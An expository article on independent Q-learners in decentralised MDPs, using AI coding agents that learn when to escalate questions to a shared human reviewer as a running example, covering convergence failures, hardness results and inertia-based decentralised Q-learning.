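# Independent learners in decentralised MDPs: when many AI agents learn at once when to ask a human

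## Agents that can act or ask a person, modelled as a decentralised MDP

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and one person often runs several at once. Each agent eventually lacks something it needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for the same user. One is compiling a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone determines when the day begins and ends. The other is writing a checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused until the user answers.

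Either agent could instead have picked the likelier answer and carried on, at the risk of building the wrong thing. Asking a human instead of acting alone is called an escalation, and the human who answers is the reviewer. A reviewer can only answer so many questions in an hour, so how long an agent waits for an answer depends on how many others have just escalated. Few designers could write the right rule for every case, but each agent can try to learn one from its own record of guesses that failed and questions that took too long. An agent that learns this way, treating the other agents as part of its environment, is an independent learner. The decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, is a mathematical model of this situation.

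### One agent, then several

The single-agent version is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent sees the state and picks an action, the state changes at random according to P, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can distinguish. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected discounted total of rewards.

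Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to several agents. Their model has:

- a set S of states of the whole system;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that one step consists of a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which depend on what all the agents do;
- one reward R(s, a, s′), common to the whole team;
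- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each combination of observations;
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

Without further conditions, this is a decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. It becomes a Dec-MDP if it is also jointly observable, meaning that the agents' observations at any step together determine the state. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, illustrate this with two robots trying to meet on a grid. Each robot sees only its own coordinates. The two readings together give the whole state, but neither robot knows it alone. If rough ground that neither robot can sense also affects their movements, joint observability fails and the problem is a Dec-POMDP. If every robot could see both positions, the problem would be a multi-agent MDP, which is far easier because standard single-agent methods can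 solve it.

In a Markov game, unlike a decentralised MDP, each agent i has its own reward function Rⁱ. In the definition of Zhang and colleagues, every agent also sees the state. There is generally no single best joint policy, so the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. A Markov game in which all the rewards are identical is a team game. Potential games, which come up later with the convergence results, include team games as a special case.

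### Escalation as an action

In this model, each of the two coding agents has a local state and two actions, proceed and escalate. The local state holds what the agent can tell about its own task: how much work remains, whether something is unclear and how much depends on it, and whether a question is already pending. It can also hold a summary of past attempts. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent may search old records for the missing answer without knowing whether the answer is there. The agent only has to remember the number of failed searches, because that number determines the chance that the next search succeeds.

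A team with one reviewer meets the joint observability condition only if the agents' local states together determine the state of both the queue and the reviewer. They determine the whole queue if each agent's local state records whether it is waiting and in what place. Wang and colleagues assume that the human is available in each period with a fixed probability, independently of the past, so there is no reviewer state to track. But a real reviewer who has just gone into an hour's meeting will stay away for an hour, and if no agent can see that, the right model is a Dec-POMDP.

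The reward needs more care than the states do. A workable common reward is the negative of the cost the team runs up in each period:

cost = Σᵢ (wᵢ · [task i unfinished] + κᵢ · [agent i submits a question] + eᵢ · [agent i acts on a wrong guess]) + η · [the reviewer answers a question]

Each bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The delay weight w, the interruption penalty κ and the answering penalty η come from Wang and colleagues, who also penalise every search. They keep κ and η separate because a question that the agent withdraws before the human reaches it has still interrupted someone. Their model has no error term e because their agents never guess and can only search, ask, or do work that does not depend on the answer. Once an agent may proceed on a guess, the reward has to penalise errors, or the agent has no reason to escalate.

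Each request also changes what the other agents face. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation model of mixed human and AI teams, sets the escalation queue in each work cycle equal to the previous queue, plus new escalations, minus those the humans resolved, and never below zero. New escalations arrive at random at a rate that rises with the amount of work the agents complete. Human capacity does not rise with it, so a backlog from one cycle carries over into the next.

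The reviewer's queue breaks the property that Goldman and Zilberstein call independent transitions. In a two-agent problem with this property, each agent's next local state depends only on its own current state and action: Pr(s₁′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s₂′) = Pr(s₁′ | s₁, a₁). Suppose the reviewer needs five minutes per answer. If agent B escalates, it gets its answer in five minutes when agent A has nothing pending, and in ten when A's question is ahead. B's state and action are the same in both cases, so its transition depends on A. The extra five minutes are congestion, the delay that one agent's request imposes on others waiting for the same reviewer. Under a common reward, B's delay also lowers A's reward. If the designers score each agent only on its own task, it doesn't, and the problem becomes a game with separate rewards instead of a Dec-MDP.

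### Q-learning and three kinds of learner

Q-learning is the method that most of the work on independent learners starts from. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, having received reward r and arrived in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

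The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the table's earlier estimate, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the entry. If the entry for escalating when uncertain is −6 (six minutes lost), and this time the agent waits ten minutes with no further consequences, then with α = 0.1 the entry moves to −6.4.

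An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it might never find out that another is better. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q-value. For a single agent in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, Q-values converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

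Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two kinds of learner in a team. An independent learner learns values only for its own actions, using the action it took and the reward that followed. A joint-action learner sees what every agent did and learns a value for each joint action, meaning each combination of the agents' actions. To choose its own action, it averages these values, weighted by how often each of the other agents has taken each action. Claus and Boutilier studied repeated games without states. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends both definitions to problems with states that agents only partly observe. He also describes a central learner, which treats the whole team as one agent and chooses everyone's action.

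To count the difference in size, suppose each agent has four local states (working, unsure about something minor, unsure about something serious, and waiting for an answer) and two actions.

| Learner | Observes | Q-values for 3 agents | Q-values for 10 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learner, one per agent | own state, own action, reward | 8 each | 8 each |
| Joint-action learner, one per agent | all states, all actions, reward | 512 each | about 1.07 billion each |
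| Central learner, one for the team | all states, all actions, reward | 512 | about 1.07 billion |

The large tables have 8ⁿ entries, one for each combination of the 4ⁿ joint states and 2ⁿ joint actions. A joint-action learner that saw everyone's actions but only its own state would need fewer, 32 for three agents and 4,096 for ten. Realistic agents have more than four local states. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) modelled robot boats as a Dec-MDP in which calling a human operator is an action, and counted more than a million joint states for five boats. A central learner also needs every agent's current state before any agent can move.

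### Why planning exactly is out of reach

If the designers already know P and R, they could in principle skip learning and compute the best joint policy. For a single agent that sees the state, this takes polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the same task is NEXP-hard for a Dec-MDP, even with two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine, one that always guesses the right path, could solve in exponential time. Some problems in NEXP are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the general Dec-MDP problem has none either. If some also take more than exponential time, as most theorists believe, then so do the worst cases of the Dec-MDP problem.

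The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a very large grid can be filled with tiles so that all neighbours match, which was already known to be NEXP-complete. In the proof's Dec-MDP, each of two agents is given a randomly chosen grid position and must choose a tile for it. Neither agent sees the other's position, but their tiles must be consistent whenever the positions coincide or touch. The agents can only be sure of avoiding a penalty if they have agreed beforehand on a complete valid tiling, so finding a good joint policy amounts to solving the tiling problem. In an earlier conference version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, under the same title, the Dec-MDP result required three agents. The third agent saw the entire state but could not act on it, which satisfied joint observability without giving the other two any more information.

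Raeissi and Farinelli cite this result and conclude, "hence learning is crucial". This common inference is slightly loose, because independent learning does not get round the theorem. Each agent learns a small table, and nothing guarantees that the resulting joint policy is the best one. Nor does a worst-case bound show that any particular escalation problem is hard. Goldman and Zilberstein found useful classes that can be solved in polynomial time, though these rely on independent transitions, and sharing a reviewer makes the agents' transitions dependent. The better argument for independent learning is probably the practical one that it needs no model of how often guesses fail or how quickly the reviewer answers. Amato also points out that agents that must learn in live use, with no central training phase, have to learn in a decentralised way.

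### Hidden state and changing policies

The transition probabilities and rewards of a Dec-MDP never change. An independent learner still does not face a fixed MDP, for two separate reasons. Both are visible in the average reward that agent i collects for action aᵢ in local state sᵢ:

r̄ᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ Pr(s₋ᵢ | sᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s₋ᵢ) · R(s, a)

The subscript −i stands for all the other agents, and the sum runs over their states and actions. The first factor is there because agent i cannot see the others' states. Facts that affect the outcome but that the agent cannot observe, such as how many requests are waiting, are called hidden state. The second factor is the other agents' policies. These change as those agents learn, which changes the environment agent i faces and makes it non-stationary.

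Suppose, in the example of agents A and B, that we count only B's time and that each guess by B has a 20% chance of an error that takes 40 minutes to repair. Guessing then adds 8 minutes on average. Escalating takes 5 minutes when A has nothing pending and 10 when A's question is ahead in the queue. If A follows a fixed policy under which its question is ahead half the time, B's estimate for escalating settles at 7.5 minutes, so B always escalates. If B could see the queue, it would escalate when the queue was empty and guess otherwise, for an average of 6.5 minutes. B's learning still converges with the queue hidden, but B permanently loses an average of one minute per decision.

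*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) proves that Q-values can converge even when the states an agent perceives do not form a Markov process. They converge if every pair of perceived state and action keeps recurring, the learning rate shrinks as one over the number of visits, and the long-run averages of cost and next state settle for each pair. The limits are the correct values for an averaged problem, which can be a poor guide to the real one. Memory can help, because a long wait last time suggests a long queue now, and Amato warns that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

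If A also learns and comes to escalate more often, so that its question is ahead 90% of the time, the average time B loses by escalating rises to 9.5 minutes. Guessing becomes the better choice for B once A's question is ahead more than 60% of the time, even though B's task and the reviewer haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment both stay fixed. Researchers also call this the moving target problem (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, 2017). The averages that Kara and Yüksel's theorem requires may then never settle, and B's own adjustments also shift the averages that A learns from.

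The two difficulties interact, since the agents' policies also determine how often the queue is long, but they need different remedies. Showing B the queue length would recover the lost minute, because B would know how long it would wait for an answer. B would still not know how long the queue will be the next time it is unsure, because that depends on what A has learned by then.

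## Theory: why the convergence proof fails when agents learn at the same time

The proof that a single Q-learner ends up with correct values doesn't apply to several agents learning at once, because it assumes the environment stays the same.

### What the single-agent theorem requires

Watkins and Dayan proved the single-agent result, convergence with probability 1, in 1992. Their theorem assumes bounded rewards and three further conditions:

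- For each state and action, the transition probabilities and the distribution of rewards stay fixed.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the successive learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … sum to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

The fixed transitions are easy to overlook because they are part of the definition of an MDP. Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy without infinite exploration. The learning rates must sum to infinity so that an estimate can move as far as it needs to from a bad starting value. Their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise from individual rewards dies out. A rate of 1/n on the nth try meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1 meets only the first, so if rewards are random, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the correct value.

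To see where the fixed environment comes in, write H for the operation that replaces every entry of a table Q with the average target of its updates:

(HQ)(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r̄ is the average reward, the sum runs over the next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, applying H to both gives tables that differ by at most γd in any entry. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to at most 9, then to at most 8.1. Only the table of correct values stays the same under H, and on average the updates pull the agent's table towards it. This argument assumes that every update uses the same H.

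### The environment that one agent faces

Suppose that every agent sees the whole state s, so that hidden state plays no part. The transition probabilities that agent i faces at time t are then

Pᵢ,ₜ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Π πⱼ,ₜ(aⱼ | s)

The sum runs over the other agents' joint actions a₋ᵢ, and the product runs over every agent j except i. P is a fixed property of the environment. The policies πⱼ,ₜ have a time index because they change as the other agents learn. The average reward of each action depends on these policies, so it changes too.

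If the other agents keep their policies fixed, the time index disappears. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that agent i then faces an ordinary MDP, whose optimal policy is a best response to the others. Q-learning's guarantee applies in full. When the others learn at the same time, the first of the three conditions fails. Designers can still satisfy the other two by making every agent explore and by shrinking the learning rates.

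In the earlier example of a shared queue, guessing became B's better choice once A escalated often enough. B's updates still pull its table towards the correct values for A's current policy, but those values keep changing as A learns. They stop changing only if A's policy settles, and A's policy may settle only if B's does.

In theory, we could restore a fixed environment for B by adding A's Q-table to the state, since that table determines how A will act and how it will change. But B can't observe A's table. Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, when the other agents have memories that agent i can't observe, agent i's problem becomes partially observable, with those memories as the hidden part of the state.

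Q-values may still converge without the guarantee, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports convergence among independent Q-learners with a shared reward, though it acknowledges that they violate the fixed-environment assumption. Its problem is easier than a reviewer's queue, however, because the analysis treats the next state as independent of the agents' actions, so only the rewards can drift. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment by Hu and Wellman on a grid game. Independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials, against 100% for Nash-Q, a method in which each agent also estimates the other agents' Q-values.

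### Two agents and one reviewer

A small example shows how the same two learners can succeed or fail. In each round, agents A and B both have a question and can either escalate it or proceed on a guess. Each cell gives A's reward, then B's:

| | B proceeds | B escalates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A proceeds | 2, 2 | 2, 4 |
| A escalates | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent that escalates alone gets a prompt answer worth 4. If both escalate, their requests collide and neither gets anything. The game has two equilibria in which one agent always escalates and the other always proceeds, for a combined reward of 6. In a third equilibrium, each escalates with probability one half and earns 2 on average, no more than if they never used the reviewer.

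There is only one state and no future to plan for, so the update reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]. Both agents start with Q(escalate) = 3 and Q(proceed) = 2, and the learning rate α is 0.5. The reward for proceeding is always 2, so Q(proceed) never changes.

| Event | A's Q(escalate) | B's Q(escalate) | Preferred actions afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | both escalate |
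| They collide | 1.5 | 1.5 | both proceed |
| A explores and escalates alone | 2.75 | 1.5 | A escalates, B proceeds |
| B explores and collides with A | 1.375 | 0.75 | both proceed |

After the first collision, the reviewer sits idle. Escalating alone would now yield 4 for either agent, but both tables still list the value of escalating as 1.5. An agent that follows its table doesn't escalate, so it never corrects this estimate. If A makes one exploratory request while B makes none, A takes over the reviewer until a single exploratory request from B undoes this.

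At this learning rate the pattern repeats indefinitely. A lone success always lifts Q(escalate) above 2, because the new value is 2 plus half of the old one. A collision always drops it below 2, because it halves a value that was below 4. If both agents explore rarely and at the same constant rate, periods when the reviewer is idle end when either agent explores, while periods when A uses the reviewer end only when B explores. The idle periods are therefore half as long on average as A's periods, and the reviewer is idle for about a third of the time. Excluding exploratory rounds, the agents together earn about 5.3 per round instead of 6.

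With a learning rate of 0.1, the first series of collisions lasts longer. Q(escalate) falls from 3 to 2.7, 2.43, 2.19 and 1.97, so both agents switch to proceeding only after four collisions. When A then explores by escalating alone, its estimate rises to 2.17 and it keeps escalating, as before. If B collides with it in the next round, A's estimate drops to 1.95 and A goes back to proceeding. But if A has one more success first, its estimate reaches 2.35, and a collision only lowers it to 2.12, so A keeps escalating. Once A's estimate is close to 4, it takes seven collisions in a row to make A stop. If B escalates in one round out of twenty, the chance that any given round starts such a run is less than one in a billion.

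The slower rate also gives random exploration more time to break the tie. Suppose A happens to explore by proceeding after the first collision. B escalates alone and rises from 2.7 to 2.83, while A stays at 2.7. Three more collisions bring A down to 1.97 and B to 2.06, so A starts to proceed and B keeps the reviewer. With a rate of 0.5, the same exploration in the opening round would put B at 3.5 and A at 3, but the next collision would drive both below 2.

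At a learning rate of 0.5, the latest reward makes up half of the new estimate, so an agent reacts to a single exploratory collision as if its partner had changed its policy for good. At 0.1, the estimate reflects roughly the last ten tries, so an occasional collision barely changes it. But the agent also adjusts slowly when its partner really has changed its policy.

### Cycling and freezing

Simultaneous learners can cycle, freeze on out-of-date estimates, or settle on a poor or good equilibrium. In the example with a rate of 0.5 and constant exploration, they cycle.

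Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, worked out when this happens in repeated games with two players and two actions each. They let the learning rate shrink towards zero, which turns the updates into differential equations and averages out the effect of any single exploratory move. They sorted the games by their equilibria, and then by whether some outcome that is not an equilibrium pays both players more than an equilibrium does. (Where there are two pure equilibria, the comparison is with the lower payoffs.)

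| Example game | Pure equilibria | Better non-equilibrium outcome for both? | Behaviour of the Q-learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching Pennies | 0 | no | converge to the mixed equilibrium |
| Spoiled Child | 0 | yes | never converge |
| Bach/Stravinsky | 2 | no | converge to one of the two |
| Chicken | 2 | yes | converge or cycle, depending on starting values |
| Deadlock | 1 | no | converge |
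| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | yes | converge or behave chaotically, depending on starting values |

Both learners move toward the better outcome for a while, until one of them discovers that it can gain by deviating. This pattern continues because the agents update their actions unevenly. An ε-greedy agent updates its preferred action almost every round and the other one rarely, so the neglected action can keep a high value long after it has stopped being a good reply. The agents can still do better than they would at equilibrium. In the simulated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Q-learners never settled, and their average payoffs were about 2.75 and 2.45, compared with 1 each at equilibrium.

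The reviewer game lies on the border between the Bach/Stravinsky and Chicken classes because proceeding pays exactly 2 whatever the other agent does, and Wunder and colleagues assume no such ties. If proceeding paid 2.1 when both agents did it, perhaps because an idle reviewer has time to catch mistakes, the game would belong to the Chicken class and convergence would depend on the starting values. If it paid 1.9, the game would belong to the Bach/Stravinsky class, where one agent ends up as the one who asks. Even that result holds only for vanishingly small learning rates. At a rate of 0.5, a single collision can still disrupt this arrangement.

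Cycling also occurs in games with continuous actions. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) studies agents that ignore their opponents as they learn, in games where the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. The agents keep oscillating when the only equilibrium is locally unstable, meaning that their best replies do not bring them back to it after a small disturbance.

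Freezing happens when exploration stops too early. If the designers in the reviewer example turn off exploration after the first collision, both agents proceed forever, each with a Q-value of 1.5 for an action that would yield 4. The agents are not at an equilibrium, since either could do better by changing its policy alone. But their Q-values no longer change, so anyone who judges by stable Q-values would wrongly conclude that learning has succeeded. This case violates the second condition of the single-agent theorem as well as the first.

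*The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a related kind of lock-in among independent Q-learners in a game that rewards taking turns. All the agents reduced their exploration on the same schedule, which ended after 75% of the episodes. They took turns less well than agents acting at random, even though they scored nearly as high on a conventional measure of how evenly rewards were spread (0.909 against 0.969). The paper suggests that once all the agents had stopped exploring at the same time, none could improve matters by starting to alternate on its own. It also argues that this kind of learner can't connect standing aside now with a reward several episodes later. Our two agents have an even more basic problem, because alternating would give each of them an average of 3, but their tables have only one state and so cannot represent whose turn it is.

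### Settling on a poor equilibrium or a good one

Learners can also converge properly and still do badly. Claus and Boutilier showed this with two team games. In the climbing game, both agents receive the reward in the cell:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), worth 11. But at first, each agent's partner chooses more or less at random. Against a random partner, a0 averages −6.3, a1 averages −7.7 and a2 averages 3.7, so A moves to a2. B moves to b2 for the same reason, and they earn 5. B then finds by exploring that b1 earns 6 against a2, and switches. A then finds that a1 earns 7 against b1, and switches too. They stay there because (a1, b1) is an equilibrium. To reach 11, both would have to switch at once, and an agent that switches to a0 or b0 alone gets −30.

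The penalty game has a penalty k, which is zero or negative:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| a1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a2 | k | 0 | 10 |

We can read this game as a problem about escalation. Two coding agents are writing programs that exchange files, and either of two formats (actions 0 and 2) gives a reward of 10 if both agents use it. Mismatched formats give a reward of k, which is negative. The middle action is to ask the reviewer, which gives 2 if both agents do it. With a partner that chooses at random, committing to a format averages (10 + k)/3 and asking averages 2/3, so asking looks better whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, Claus and Boutilier found that convergence to the middle equilibrium was virtually certain. The agents would ask every time, even though they could have received 10 by settling on a format. The closer k is to zero, the more often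 learners reach one of the good equilibria. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses both games as tests, with penalties down to −100.

The mechanism, which Garrido-Merchán calls relative overgeneralisation, is that averaging over an unpredictable partner penalises cautious actions less than actions that need coordination. More training does not fix this. Garrido-Merchán computes the long-run behaviour of a noisy learning rule in a stag hunt, a game with a safe equilibrium worth 3 and a riskier one worth 4. As the noise vanishes, the agents spend 99.995% of their time at the safe equilibrium.

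Information about other agents' actions may not help much either. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent ones on a simple coordination game, because they still judged each action by its average payoff against the partner's past behaviour. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds something similar for the climbing game. Agents trained with a critic, a value estimate that guides learning, receive the same policy updates on average whether the critic uses everyone's actions or only their own.

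A frozen pair and a pair at a poor equilibrium can look alike, but they need different remedies. When both agents in the reviewer game have stopped escalating, their estimates are wrong, and a single exploratory request would reveal the error. At (a1, b1) in the climbing game, A is right to expect −30 from a0 while B plays b1, so extra exploration by one agent would only confirm that estimate.

Independent learners can still coordinate when they learn at the same time. Claus and Boutilier gave two of them a game with a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, and the agents soon coordinated, on each of the two options in about half of the trials. They also argue informally for a more general theorem about repeated team games without states. It states that both independent and joint-action learners reach an equilibrium if they satisfy the usual conditions on learning rates and sampling,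 always leave some chance of every action, and let exploration fade to zero. That equilibrium may not be the best one, and Claus and Boutilier warn that fading exploration can make recovery from an early mistake very slow. For individual Q-learning, a related algorithm, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) lists convergence proofs only for two-player games that are zero-sum or have a common reward.

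### What no learning rule can guarantee in general

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a large class of alternatives to Q-learning cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learners use even less information, since they don't observe the others' strategies. The theorem covers uncoupled rules that are deterministic and smooth, run in continuous time, and respond only to the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell construct games for which no such rule reliably converges to equilibrium in all similar games, however small the neighbourhood considered. This happens even when each game has only one equilibrium, so the failure doesn't come from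 having to choose between several.

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses three players arranged in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to choose differently from the next. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise 50–50. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can move the equilibrium so that player 1 randomises 51–49 while the others stay at 50–50. A learning rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest at that point in the original game. If player 1 alone drifts from 50–50, the rule therefore doesn't move it back, and the same is true of the other two players. So the matrix that describes small movements around the original equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues then sum to zero, which means they cannot all have negative real parts, as they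 must for the kind of stability Hart and Mas-Colell require.

Hart and Mas-Colell list uncoupled rules that do converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum and two-player potential games. Other uncoupled rules stay close to an equilibrium most of the time, or reach a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be linked. The theorem also does not cover rules with randomness and memory, such as ε-greedy Q-learning, whose table is a form of memory. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium in any game that has one.

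A rule of this kind would work for the two agents and their reviewer. Each agent repeats its action if neither agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was the best reply to the other's. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Eventually one agent escalates and the other proceeds for two rounds in a row, and from then on neither changes. But the rule requires each agent to see what the other did. An agent that proceeds can't infer this from its reward, which is 2 whatever the other agent does.

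Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked for something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. An agent's regret is the difference between what it would have earned with the best fixed policy, given what the others actually did, and what it did earn. In the frozen reviewer example, each agent earns 2 per round and would have earned 4 by always escalating, so its regret grows by 2 every round. In games with a single state, efficient algorithms can drive every agent's average regret to zero, with each agent learning independently. Foster and colleagues proved that this does not extend to Markov games in general, where each agent has its own reward:

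- With two agents whose policies depend only on the current state and time step, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a sequence of independent policies with vanishing average regret for both, unless PPAD = P.
- With three agents, the same holds for policies that also use the history, unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD problems in polynomial time.
- When the game is unknown and has m agents, any algorithm needs a number of queries to the game that is exponential in m, however much computing power it has.

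PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and most theorists believe that the hardest problems in it have no efficient solution. The first two problems are hard even when every agent sees the state, the designer knows the whole game and one central program computes everyone's policies, so their difficulty doesn't come from a lack of information.

Like the NEXP-hardness of Dec-MDPs, these are worst-case results. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, so it does not rule out two or three agents learning an unknown game from a reasonable number of samples. Foster and colleagues also explain why earlier positive results still hold. Agents can achieve low regret efficiently if they share a source of random numbers, or if they know the game and each compares itself only with fixed policies that ignore the history. The second condition can be a very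 weak standard. Foster and colleagues give a small game in which all such policies do equally badly and one that uses the history does much better.

The two computational results also don't apply to team games with a visible state and a fixed number of agents. In these games the best joint policy is an equilibrium, because any change that helped one agent would help the whole team. Standard single-agent planning finds this policy in polynomial time, and if the agents play it in every episode, none of them has any regret. This solution requires a common reward, so it isn't available when designers score each agent on its own questions and delays. It also isn't available when the agents share a reward but can't see the whole state, and the NEXP-hardness result applies instead.

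## Theory: conditions under which independent learners do converge

When every agent in a team sees the whole state and the designers know the transition probabilities and rewards, standard planning finds the best joint policy. Independent learners can reach an equilibrium in such a team without knowing those probabilities and rewards. The guarantees below apply to agents that change their policies rarely, change them in small steps, or act one at a time.

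### Freezing policies during exploration phases

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, modified Q-learning so that agents update their Q-values at every step but their policies only occasionally. Each agent sees the whole state, its own actions and its own rewards, and need not know that other agents exist. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with any deterministic policy as its baseline.
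2. For a fixed number of steps, called an exploration phase, it follows the baseline, except that with a small probability ρ it picks an action at random. It updates its Q-values after each step, using a learning rate that shrinks with the number of tries in that phase.
3. When the phase ends, it lists every policy whose actions come within a tolerance δ of the highest Q-value in every state.
4. If the baseline is on the list, the agent keeps it. If not, the agent still keeps it with probability λ, called the inertia, and otherwise switches to a random policy from the list.
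5. The agent resets its learning rate and begins the next phase.

All agents begin and end their phases together. During a phase, the other agents' policies, including their rate of random exploration ρ, stay fixed, so agent i faces an ordinary MDP and the single-agent theorem applies. Agent i learns Q-values that assume the other agents sometimes explore, so ρ must be small enough not to change which action has the highest Q-value.

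The two-agent reviewer game from the previous section shows why the agents also need inertia. An agent that escalates alone gets 4, an agent that proceeds gets 2, and two agents that escalate together get nothing. Suppose both start by proceeding and ρ is 0.1. Half of the random picks match the baseline, so each agent escalates in 5% of rounds. By the end of a long phase, each has learned that escalating is worth about 3.8. Without inertia, both switch to escalating and collide throughout the next phase. They then learn that escalating is worth about 0.2, so both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever. With an inertia of 0.5, there is a 50% chance at each update that exactly one of them switches. That puts them at an equilibrium, where neither has a reason to switch again. After ten updates, the chance that they still haven't reached an equilibrium is less than 0.1%.

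### Weakly acyclic games

The same process works in any weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of strict best replies, made by one agent at a time, leads to an equilibrium. A strict best reply is a policy that does as well as possible against the other agents' current policies and improves on the agent's present policy in at least one state. Best replies may form cycles, as long as some sequence of strict best replies leads out of every cycle to an equilibrium. Inertia lets the agents follow that sequence, because there is always some probability that only the next agent in it changes its policy while the others keep theirs.

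Every team game with finitely many states and actions is weakly acyclic. When one agent switches to a strict best reply, the common reward rises from at least one starting state and falls from none, so a sequence of these switches never returns to an earlier joint policy. There are only finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the sequence must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

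Agents with separate rewards may not have this property. Suppose a reviewer holds a morning and an afternoon session, and agents A and B each choose one for their questions. A's questions build on B's, so A gets better answers when the reviewer handles both in the same session. B's questions are urgent, and sharing a session with A delays the answers. A therefore does best by choosing the same session as B, while B does best by choosing the one A didn't. Their best replies cycle forever, and no deterministic equilibrium exists.

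Arslan and Yüksel proved three convergence results for weakly acyclic games. For any ε the designers choose, if every phase is long enough, then from some phase on the agents are at an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in each phase. If the phases grow without limit, this probability tends to 1. If they grow fast enough, the policies settle permanently at an equilibrium with probability 1. A variant compares the baseline with one randomly chosen alternative in each phase. It needs two sets of Q-values instead of one, but it also converges in some games where best replies alone would not.

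The theorem also requires the tolerance δ to be positive, to allow for noise, but below a threshold that depends on how far apart the Q-values of different actions are. In the reviewer game the relevant gap is 2. Designers of a real system wouldn't know the gap in advance, and too large a tolerance would let an agent keep a policy slightly worse than the best one.

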